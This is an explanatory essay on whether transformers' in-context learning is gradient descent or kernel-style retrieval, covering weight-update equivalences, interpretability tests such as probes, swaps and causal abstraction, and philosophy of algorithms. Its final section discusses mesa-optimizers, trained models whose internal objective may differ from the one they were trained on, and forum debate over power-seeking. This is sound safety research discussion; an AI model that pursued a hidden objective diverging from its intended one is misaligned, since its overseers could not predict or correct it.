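Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove an equivalence that covers practically any transformer. They start with a single block, in which an attention layer passes its output to a feed-forward network that begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for the test input when the prompt contains no examples, and $a + \delta$ the output when it does. Everything the network receives from the examples is then in $\delta$. To get the same result without the examples, we would need a change $M$ to the weights such that

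$$(W + M)\,a = W(a + \delta)$$

Subtracting $Wa$ from both sides leaves $Ma = W\delta$. Many matrices satisfy this, and the one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

$$M = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

It works for any nonzero $a$, because $a^\top a = \lVert a\rVert^2$. $M$ is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change of weights can have.

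For example, let $a = (1, 0)$ and $\delta = (0, 1)$, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the examples in the prompt, the network computes $W$ times $(1, 1)$, which is $(3, 1)$. Without them, $(W + M)$ times $(1, 0)$ also gives $(3, 1)$. In a standard block, which adds its input to its output, the examples also change a bias vector by exactly $\delta$. Dherin and colleagues extend the result to a stack of such blocks.

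$M$ depends on the test input, whereas a fitted linear model uses the same weights for every test input, so the resemblance to learning is limited even though the examples produce new weights. Suppose another test input has the attention output $(0, 1)$ without the examples. Multiplying the old $M$ by that vector gives zero, so the old $M$ has no effect and we need a different $M$ for this input. Computing $M$ also requires $\delta$, which we get by running attention over the examples, so the layer has already processed the examples before we can compute $M$.

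The derivation doesn't rely on any property of attention either. Dherin and colleagues point out that it holds for any layer that can take an input with or without a context, including recurrent layers. It would hold even if the layer computed something irrelevant to the task, such as the number of vowels in the prompt.

### Gradient descent, one token at a time

Dherin and colleagues then add the context tokens one by one. If $A_i$ is the attention output after $i$ tokens, the equivalent weights change by

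$$W_{i+1} - W_i = \frac{W_0\,(A_{i+1} - A_i)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

This is a step of online gradient descent, with learning rate $1/\lVert a\rVert^2$, on the loss

$$L_i(W) = \operatorname{trace}(\Delta_i^\top W), \qquad \Delta_i = W_0\,(A_i - A_{i+1})\,a^\top$$

The trace here multiplies the matching entries of $\Delta_i$ and $W$ and adds them up, so the gradient is $\Delta_i$. The loss changes with each token. Each loss is linear in the weights, so it has no minimum to approach, and we can write it down only once we know the step it is supposed to produce.

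Any sequence of numbers follows gradient descent in this sense, even if no learning produced it. Suppose a thermometer shows 14 degrees, then 17, then 15. With a learning rate of 1, the reading $w$ takes one gradient step on the loss $-3w$ and another on the loss $2w$.

Dherin and colleagues make much the same point about their own result. They say that the gradient form follows algebraically from adding up updates, and that the informative part is what the gradient measures, which is how much each new token changes the attention output. They also stress that the hardware never performs the weight update, and that the result holds for any prompt and any weights, "including initialization".

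### What the experiments add

Dherin and colleagues ran four experiments to show that the equivalent weight changes are related to learning, all on linear regression with two-dimensional inputs.

The first test compared the two sides of the equation in a trained 10-layer transformer. The outputs of the blocks agreed to within about a millionth. This confirms that rounding errors don't build up, but an untrained model should pass the same test.

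The second experiment could have failed. The feed-forward matrix of a trained one-layer transformer was fine-tuned on the context examples, one at a time, and these updates were compared with the changes that the formula gives for the same examples in the prompt. The test error fell similarly in both cases, and the two sets of updates pointed in similar directions. The falling error only reflects that a trained model learns from its prompt. The similar directions are more interesting, but the experiment had no untrained model as a baseline, and adding that baseline to earlier experiments removed much of their evidence that prompting resembles fine-tuning.

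Next, Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent network. With attention, the weight changes shrank towards zero as the prompt grew, while with the recurrent network they stayed unstable. They take this to explain why recurrent networks learn less well from prompts. The attention result has a simpler explanation. Softmax attention computes an average, and the hundredth item usually moves an average less than the second did, even in an untrained model.

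The last experiment is the most relevant to the learning description, which needs one set of weights that works for every test input. The researchers computed a separate weight change for each of up to 100 test inputs, fitted a single matrix to these changes, and tried it on 100 new inputs. The more inputs they used for the fit, the closer the patched model's output came to that of the model with the full prompt. In this one-block model, the context does act much like a fixed change of weights. However, the researchers computed the matrix themselves, outside the model, with a least-squares fit.

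### Identities that can't fail and claims that can

Dherin and colleagues' theorem is true whether a trained transformer fits a model to its examples or only averages their labels, so it gives no reason to favor either explanation. It is also true of a transformer that ignores its examples, for which $\delta$ and $M$ are zero. The same goes for the dual form and for Ren and Liu's rewriting of softmax attention as a gradient step.

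The claim that a trained linear attention layer takes a gradient step on the squared error of its context examples depends on the layer's weights. It would be false for a layer with random matrices, which would mix up inputs and labels. It can also be false after training, as it was when von Oswald and colleagues trained a layer with a single softmax head.

A universal identity can become a specific claim if we add conditions on the weights. Dherin and colleagues do this for linear attention by choosing matrices much like those von Oswald and colleagues wrote by hand. With that choice, which supplies all the content of the claim, the linear losses produce the same update as one gradient step on the squared error over all the examples.

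Some results that hold for all weights are still informative because, unlike a rewritten formula, they narrow down what training could have produced. A softmax head whose values are the labels can't predict anything above the largest label, and a forward pass can't use errors from layers it hasn't reached.

It also leaves a lot of freedom in how to describe the result. Like Dai and colleagues, Ren and Liu take the starting weights from the test input's tokens and the gradient step from the context examples. Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Brewing Knowledge in Context*, do the reverse. They describe the starting weights as the product of knowledge distillation, which trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. Here the student is the implicit model and the teacher is the attention layer's value matrix. One gradient step from zero on the squared distance between their outputs gives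 the required sum.

The algebra is correct, but the order of terms doesn't change a sum, so the formula gives no reason to prefer either assignment of roles. It would hold equally well for a random value matrix that contained nothing useful to learn. Li and colleagues also prove that the distilled weights become more biased as the prompt's examples differ more from the target task. This prediction is sensible, but Han and colleagues' kernel account makes a similar one.

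### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

A claim about how a model works gains support when it survives tests that it could have failed:

1. The model and the algorithm give the same outputs, as when a 16-layer transformer's predictions nearly matched least squares.
2. They still agree on unfamiliar inputs, as when a trained linear layer and a gradient step overshot by the same amount on large inputs.
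3. The trained weights match weights that someone wrote by hand for the algorithm, as they did in that linear layer.
4. Experimenters can decode the algorithm's intermediate results from the activations, as they did with the least-squares weights in the 16-layer transformer.
5. Altering such a result inside the model changes the output in the way the algorithm predicts, as when researchers copied class information between prompts with invented labels.

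Testing a model on unfamiliar inputs helps identify its algorithm only where the candidate algorithms make different predictions. Matching its weights to those of a hand-written version is convincing evidence, but this is rarely possible because both must store information in the same way. Decoding the model's intermediate steps can in principle distinguish two algorithms that make the same predictions.

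The order is rough, though, because decoding is easy to get wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study in which the standard analysis of the time found "responses" to photographs of people in brain scans of a dead salmon. In the AI version, researchers fed 300 film reviews to BERT, an older language model, with random weights. A simple probe could predict from its activations, better than chance, whether a review was positive. The network had learned nothing about reviews, but its activations still contained some information about the words. The paper recommends also running every such analysis on a randomised copy of the model. With probes, this removes some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller.

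The fifth test checks whether the model uses information present in its activations. Suppose a transformer trained on regression seems to store a fitted weight $w$ in some part of its activations. The examples in one prompt fit $w = 2$, those in another fit $w = 3$, and the test input is 4 in both. The experimenter copies that part of the activations from the second run into the first. If the model uses the stored weight, its prediction in the first run should change from 8 to 12.

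The experimenter has to make this change in the finished model, because retraining lets the rest of the network adapt, as happened with the test-time training layers that did equally well with the gradient reversed. Even in a finished model, finding no effect proves little. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that when researchers disable an important attention head, backup heads often compensate by contributing more.

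### Several explanations can pass

A successful swap doesn't prove that an explanation is the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list the possible explanations and test them. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check passes.

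The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each part could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways. They also started from algorithms, trying only two, and looked for places in the network where each fitted. Both passed every swap, and one or the other fitted perfectly in 159 places.

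The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of gate interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm fitted rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such place. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either. The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute several logic gates at once, up to about four, so a model that performs many tasks may have fewer rival explanations.

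These are toy networks, but there is some evidence from real ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative groups that could do the same job were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less so when it was high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the alternative circuits in its experiments were not functionally interchangeable, so it matters which one a researcher reports.

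Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this is a problem. Several explanations can serve equally well if the purpose is to predict or control a model. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Settling on a single explanation requires stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues suggest, as one criterion, that an explanation should account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving any component out.

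### When the mapping does the work

To run the swapping test, someone has to decide which part of the activations corresponds to which quantity in the algorithm. Causal abstraction formalizes this choice as a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if there is a mapping under which swapping a value has the same effect on the output in both. The definition doesn't require the mapping to be linear, but researchers usually use only linear ones, which can spread a variable over many neurons but can't transform it in more complicated ways.

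*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a restriction the test is trivial, because any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof has five assumptions. The inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must preserve all the information about the input, and for every possible output, some setting of the layer's activations must produce it. The network must have room for the algorithm's variables, and it must solve the task.

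The rough reason is that if the activations contain the whole input, a complicated enough mapping can recover it and compute the algorithm's variables itself, even if the network never computed them. When a variable's value is swapped, the mapping can pick activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. A transformer that solves least-squares problems could therefore appear to implement gradient descent and also Newton's iteration, provided it had room for the steps of both.

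In practice, flexible nonlinear mappings worked even on networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, the order of the names. A model with 410 million weights began to get such sentences right after about 3,000 training steps, but with a nonlinear mapping it passed nearly all the swaps at every stage, including before training. With a linear mapping, its score roughly followed its ability to do the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

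That seems to justify insisting on linear mappings, and Sutter and colleagues recommend them where there is reason to think the model stores a quantity linearly. The dilemma in their title arises because models also seem to store some information nonlinearly, which linear mappings would miss.

Linear mappings can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. In 27 + 64, the last digits add up to more than 9, so a 1 carries over to the tens. If the model stores the carry somewhere, replacing it with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found a linear mapping that produced such changes in many cases, but it did so by combining two unrelated directions in the activations. One differed between sums with and without a carry, and the other could raise or lower the answer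 by ten.

When they erased both directions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. They could also tie the carry to changes other than ten, which makes no arithmetical sense. A transformer could appear to store a fitted regression weight in the same way, if one direction happened to vary with the weight and another happened to raise the prediction. A swap is therefore more convincing if erasing the same part of the activations also makes the model's predictions worse, although backup components can compensate for the erased part.

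*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three further safeguards: giving each variable its own separate part of the system, penalising mappings that assume away a causal influence, and altering several variables at once. According to the paper, these reduce the problem but do not remove it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply more philosophically, comparing the 2025 theorem with the "triviality" arguments of Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that on a loose enough definition, physical systems implement computations far too easily. Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements all those algorithms in a minimal sense, because each mapping gives real control over its output. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is explanatory. We rarely want to explain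 only the behaviour we have already seen, so a good explanation should also help predict what the model will do with new inputs or after more training.

A contrived mapping is likely to fail that requirement. When Sutter and colleagues tested their nonlinear mappings on sentences with names not used in the fitting, the mappings scored low. The requirement also limits the claim "this model does least squares" to a definite range of inputs. For Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformer, the claim holds on inputs like those in training but not on inputs three times as large.

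## Is either description the right one?

Neither description is right for every model. For one layer of linear attention, both describe the same calculation. The learning description better predicts the behaviour of deeper transformers trained on regression problems, while the retrieval description works better for language models that copy a label from the prompt. The two descriptions also overlap, because looking up examples can be a way of learning from them.

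### What would make a description right?

Someone who calls one description the right one could mean any of four things:

- It is true where the other is false. For instance, a model that predicts a value above the largest label can't be averaging the labels.
- It explains more, such as why extra layers help or why training produced this model.
- It makes better predictions about new cases, such as longer prompts or inputs with more dimensions.
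- It is closer to the steps that the model carries out.

A description can do well in one sense and badly in another. Suppose a simple calculator works out 6 × 7 by adding 7 six times. The description "it multiplies" is true, predicts every answer and explains why people use the device. The description "it adds repeatedly" is also true, but it is closer to the steps and predicts that 600 × 7 will take a hundred times as long.

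### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which to describe a system that processes information. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply them to AI. One of Marr's own examples was a cash register. The rules of arithmetic explain why the order of the items doesn't affect the total, and they do so whatever is inside the machine. The last column of this table applies the levels to a regression-trained transformer:

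| Level | What it covers | Regression-trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | The problem and its ideal solution | Predict the label with the lowest expected squared error, which ridge regression does for Gaussian data |
| Algorithmic | The steps that approximate the solution | Gradient descent, Newton's iteration or averaging |
| Implementation | The parts that carry out the steps | Attention heads, MLPs and their weights |

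Whether the two descriptions compete depends on the kind of kernel regression. Kernel ridge regression specifies an answer but not how to compute it, so a model can do it by gradient descent. A kernel smoother is a specific procedure that gives a different answer. It competes with gradient descent as a description of the algorithm, except where the two coincide, as they nearly do for a single gradient step from zero.

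Marr's levels also help sort the evidence. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* treats its comparisons of predictions as evidence about the computational level and its probes as evidence about the algorithmic level.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that earlier writers applied Marr's levels to the training process, where the algorithmic level is the learning algorithm that engineers chose. It argues that researchers can now study trained models at that level too. The dispute over in-context learning is about the trained model's algorithm, which engineers did not choose.

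### When are two procedures the same algorithm?

Someone who knew every step of a model's computation could still be unsure what to call the procedure. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise definition of "the same algorithm" fits the way people use the phrase.

One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The modern version divides and keeps the remainder. Dividing 21 by 6 leaves 3, which divides 6 exactly, so the answer is 3. Euclid subtracted the smaller number from the larger until the two were equal. His version reduces 21 to 15, then 9, then 3, and then reduces 6 to 3. Most mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm, although subtraction takes more steps and doesn't require knowing how to divide.

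Blass and colleagues argue that whether two algorithms are the same depends on the purpose of the comparison. In one example, a program that needs the output of a second program can either store the whole output or recompute each character when it needs it, which is slower but uses less memory. A programmer who is short of memory would call these different algorithms, while others would call the choice a detail. Linear attention offers a similar choice between keeping a running sum and keeping the list of examples. An engineer who needs to save memory should treat these as different, but they are the same for someone who only wants to know what the model will predict.

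Small changes can also add up to a new algorithm. Quicksort sorts a list by picking one element and separating the smaller elements from the larger ones. Picking the median of three or five elements seems to leave the algorithm unchanged, but finding the median of the entire list is practically as hard as sorting it.

Gradient descent can similarly be turned into Newton's iteration by preconditioning the step, then letting the preconditioner depend on the prompt, then making it approximate the inverse more and more closely. No single change clearly turns gradient descent into a different method, which may be why researchers disagree about what to call GD++.

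Blass and colleagues consider programs that specify the state before and after each step but not what happens in between, so two readers may see different processes within one step. If an attention layer counts as one step, one reader may see a look-up and another a gradient step. The difference would be real only under a more detailed description of the layer, such as one that specifies whether it computes the fitted weights before using the test input.

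Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* also calls the judgement subjective. It puts every possible definition between two extremes. One extreme counts each program as its own algorithm, so even the list and running-sum versions of linear attention differ. The other counts all programs that compute the same function as one algorithm, so all programs that solve least squares exactly share an algorithm.

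*When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its title with the earlier paper by Blass and colleagues, replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs. The distance is based on the chains of transformations that turn one program into the other without changing what it computes. Such a measure would suit GD++, which lies somewhere between gradient descent and Newton's iteration. But it wouldn't apply directly, because a trained model rarely computes exactly the same function as a textbook method.

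### Gradient descent, because it covers many layers

The main argument for preferring gradient descent is that it describes a whole stack of layers, while smoothing describes one layer at a time. The group that made this argument later tested it in a setting closer to language modelling. For *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next vector in a sequence, without labelled examples. In the simplest version, each vector was the previous one multiplied by a random matrix, plus some noise, with a new matrix for each sequence. Each past vector and its successor could therefore serve as a context example.

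In both the retrieval and learning descriptions, a model could begin with an early attention layer that copies each item into the token of the item after it, as in an induction head. Later layers could then average the successors of similar items, which is retrieval, or fit a matrix by least squares, which is learning.

These two methods produce different errors as the number of dimensions grows, even if the number of examples grows in proportion. With two examples per dimension, all in random directions, the closest example is on average about 36 degrees from the test input in 2 dimensions, about 62 degrees in 20 and about 78 degrees in 200. A kernel smoother soon has no similar examples to average, whereas the error of well-tuned ridge regression hardly changes. Von Oswald and colleagues confirmed this on their sequences, where the smoother did poorly even with the best bandwidth.

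They then compared trained transformers with standard softmax attention to their gradient-based method. Models with three and seven layers had almost exactly the same errors as three and seven steps of the method, at every context length. The researchers had tuned the method for accuracy, not resemblance to the models, which makes the match more convincing.

A separate test replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. With long enough vectors, this made little difference to the error except in the first layer, which does the copying. An averaging head needs the softmax to single out similar examples, so the result is evidence against retrieval in the later layers.

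This is good evidence that the learning description predicts these models better, but weaker evidence for gradient descent in particular. In the method that matched the models, most layers don't use the successors. They bring the test input closer to its product with the inverse matrix from ridge regression. One gradient step from zero then produces the prediction, and that step is also a look-up, with a similarity measure that the earlier layers have corrected.

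Probes suggest that the trained models did some of both. Deeper layers held a more accurate version of the transformed input, as the method requires, and a more accurate prediction of the next item. The improving prediction is weaker evidence, because almost any network that builds up its answer layer by layer would show it.

### Kernel regression, because it matches the attention weights

An experimenter can read attention weights directly from a model, but needs a probe or a derivation to find an implicit model's weights. Han and colleagues come closest to preferring the kernel description for this reason. In their experiments, one head's attention predicted most of GPT-J's answers on film reviews.

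The case for kernel regression is strong if the right description is the one closest to the steps the model carries out, since a softmax head averages its values by similarity. But in a deep model, a layer's attention weights may differ from the weights of the original labels in the final prediction. In the two-example problem, both layers of linear attention give the second example a weight of 0, yet its label has a weight of −0.25 in the final prediction.

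Attention weights therefore support the kernel description only where the values still carry the labels. The values seem to do so in the language models that classify text with invented labels, where copying activations between prompts showed which heads retrieve the label. They don't in transformers that fit a regression over several layers.

### Bayesian prediction behind both

Both descriptions could also be approximations to Bayesian prediction, each for a different kind of data. Training pushes a model towards the best possible predictor for its data, which is the Bayesian one. For linear regression with Gaussian weights and noise, that predictor is ridge regression, which gradient descent approaches. For text from hidden Markov models, Han and colleagues showed that the Bayesian predictor is close to a kernel sum. Von Oswald and colleagues similarly identify their sequence models' algorithm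 with finding the most probable parameters under the correct prior.

This position explains why training would produce such models. Ku and colleagues point out that the training objective is the one aspect of a language model that people understand well, because they wrote it. The position also leads to predictions that don't follow from either of the other descriptions. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. There would be no reason for a method that used only the examples in the prompt, whether by averaging or fitting, to favour 30.

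However, Bayesian prediction specifies only the answer, not the procedure a model uses to reach it. A Bayesian interpretation is also easy to find after the fact. Ridge regression with any positive penalty is the Bayesian answer for some combination of noise and prior, so calling a model Bayesian means little unless somebody knows the distribution of its training data. Experimenters know it for synthetic regression problems, but nobody has a comparable description of all the text used to train a language model. And transformers trained on a large but fixed set of regression tasks can solve new tasks because they fall short of the Bayesian answer for the training tasks.

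In reply to this kind of objection, Ku and colleagues argue that a Bayesian model is useful even for a system that only roughly approximates it, because the deviations show what has to be explained at the other levels of analysis. For example, when von Oswald and colleagues gave the sequence models ordinary regression prompts, with inputs and labels alternating, the error rose briefly before it fell. Language models sometimes show the same pattern.

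They traced part of the problem to the copying layer, which pairs every item with the next one. In the prompt $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$, it correctly pairs $x_1$ with $y_1$ and $x_2$ with $y_2$, but it also pairs $y_1$ with the unrelated $x_2$. Least squares on the same pairs showed the same brief rise. Adding a specially trained separator token between the examples improved the predictions considerably.

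An ideal regression predictor wouldn't make this mistake, so we need an algorithmic-level description to explain it. But the mistake isn't evidence for fitting over averaging, because an induction head forms its pairs in the same way.

### Only a choice of words

One could also hold that a model's equations fully describe its mechanism, and that any further description is only a choice of words. Dherin and colleagues come close to this view when they grant that the gradient form of their theorem follows from algebra. The full title of *Softmax ≥ Linear* combines the two descriptions in the phrase "kernel gradient descent". Ott treats gradient descent as one of two useful perspectives on in-context learning and chooses to work with it.

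This position is correct for a single layer of linear attention but too strong for deeper models, where "the model averages labels" and "the model fits them" lead to different predictions, and experiments can test which is more accurate.

People can also have a model's equations and still be unsure what it is doing. In their six-layer models with linear attention, von Oswald and colleagues found that the trained matrices were so regular that 16 numbers per attention head could replace 3,200 with almost no loss. This gave them a short, nearly exact formula for the whole model, but they still had trouble matching it to their own hand-built method, and used probes to look for signs of that method. Describing a model as fitting or averaging is useful because it lets people anticipate what the model will do with a longer prompt or an unusual input.

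### Does retrieval exclude learning?

Statisticians count nearest-neighbour averaging and kernel smoothing as learning algorithms. They are sometimes called lazy learners because they only store the examples and do no other computation until a test input arrives. But they improve with experience. If the bandwidth of a kernel smoother shrinks slowly enough as examples accumulate, its predictions approach the true function. So evidence that a model retrieves examples doesn't show that it fails to learn from them.

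Whether the model's answer comes from the prompt or from its weights matters more than which description is right. A model that answers with an invented label has learned it from the prompt, while a model that completes a list of countries and capitals recalls the next capital from what training stored in its weights.

In the sequence experiments, a transformer can't reach a low error by memorising a matrix, because every sequence has its own random one. Von Oswald and colleagues relate this to the debate over whether language models are "stochastic parrots" that merely repeat correlations from their training data. Their models clearly do more than that. But an averaging head would also have to take its information from the sequence, so this is evidence of learning from context in general, whichever method the model uses.

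Retrieval can even take the form of gradient descent. An associative memory is a network that recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy, and *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) is about its connections with attention. For stored patterns $k_1, \ldots, k_n$, consider the function

$$E(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert q \rVert^2 - \ln \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(k_i \cdot q)$$

One gradient step on $E$ with a step size of 1 replaces the query $q$ with

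$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(k_i \cdot q)}{\sum_{j} \exp(k_j \cdot q)}\; k_i$$

This is softmax attention with the patterns as both keys and values. If the stored patterns are $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, the query $(1, 0)$ moves to about $(2.86, 0.14)$ after one step and is almost exactly $(3, 0)$ after two. The layer has retrieved a stored pattern by gradient descent. But each step changes the query while the patterns stay fixed, whereas a gradient step in the learning description changes the weights of a predictor.

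### Are these models mesa-optimizers?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that is itself an optimizer. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score well on an "objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". On this definition, behaviour alone doesn't make something an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap isn't an optimizer even though it keeps water in the bottle, because the person who designed it did the searching.

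"Risks from Learned Optimization" raised the concern that a model that is itself an optimizer could have a different objective from the one it was trained on. For example, an agent might be trained to find doors in mazes where all the doors happen to be red. In a maze with blue doors, it might still look for doors, or it might head for anything red.

The learning description bears on this concern because it includes a loss that the model reduces, which the retrieval description normally does not. Von Oswald and colleagues call their sequence models mesa-optimizers. In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, a workshop version of the same work, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues say that mesa-optimization has two steps, building an internal objective and then solving it. In the sequence models, the copying layer builds the objective, since it determines which pairs the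 later layers fit. In a talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, von Oswald put the hypothesis more boldly, describing next-token prediction itself as a gradient-based mesa-optimizer inside the transformer.

The group's first paper had already started an argument on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, under a post called *paper transformers learn in context by gradient descent*. A commenter named davidad took the paper as strong evidence that mesa-optimizers are real. Someone objected that most worries about optimizers, such as power-seeking, depend on what they optimize, and don't arise when the objective ignores the real-world consequences of outputs. The reply was that Hubinger and colleagues' definition doesn't mention consequences, and that a stricter one would exclude even the gradient descent that trains neural networks. Both sides accepted that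 these transformers don't seek power.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, argued that the models don't meet the definition because they contain no explicit objective. Unlike a program that can differentiate any function it is given, the transformers compute a single fixed formula that happens to be the derivative of something, so nobody could "retarget" them to a different loss. nostalgebraist wrote that counting such programs as optimizers makes the term vacuous, since for any program one can define some function that it maximises. He was willing to say that the models implement gradient descent on squared error, as long as this means one fixed procedure.

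The two-example problem shows what retargeting would involve. On squared error, one gradient step from zero gives the weights $(2, 1.5)$. On absolute error, the step uses only the sign of each error and gives $(1, 0.5)$. Changing the second label from 3 to 6 would change the squared-error step but not the absolute-error step. A linear attention layer with fixed weights can't reproduce this behavior, because its output is a weighted sum of the labels. The user could replace the labels with their signs beforehand, but then the user, not the layer, would be doing the retargeting.

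So nostalgebraist is right about these layers, but his standard is demanding. A least-squares routine in a statistics package can't switch to absolute error either, and many people would still say that it optimizes. A commenter in the thread suggested that there may be no clear cutoff, and asked about cases in between, such as a transformer that could switch between three losses depending on the prompt, or one that would switch if an experimenter changed a single weight.

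Naming a loss that a model's behaviour minimises isn't enough to show that the model is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a brick has an objective that fits its behaviour, namely to do exactly what it does. A kernel smoother has a more natural objective, the weighted squared error that its average minimises. The case for calling a model an optimizer is stronger when the model computes errors and keeps reducing them, as the hand-built stacks of linear attention do. It would be stronger still if researchers could find a representation of the objective inside a model, change it, and see the model optimise the new objective.

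The sequence models are a harmless example of how an internal objective can differ from what a user wants. On regression prompts, their objective includes fitting the unrelated pairs as well as the real ones, because every item in their training data depended on the one before it.

Other forum posts question what these results imply for larger systems. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* warns against expecting a network to contain an "optimization module" that is clearly separate from the rest. This agrees with the constructions, in which the optimization is spread over the layers. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* discusses its writer's argument that training should rarely discover optimization algorithms that run in a loop. He at first thought the paper had refuted this argument, but then decided it hadn't, because the result came from simplified one-layer transformers trained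 on very particular problems.

The paper's first author accepted a similar limit in the thread, agreeing that the group had explained the mechanism only for attention-only transformers on simple problems. The later sequence experiments went further, using seven-layer softmax transformers with MLPs, trained only on next-item prediction. But the data were still synthetic, and von Oswald and colleagues present these models as a toy example of mesa-optimization that needs study outside controlled experiments.
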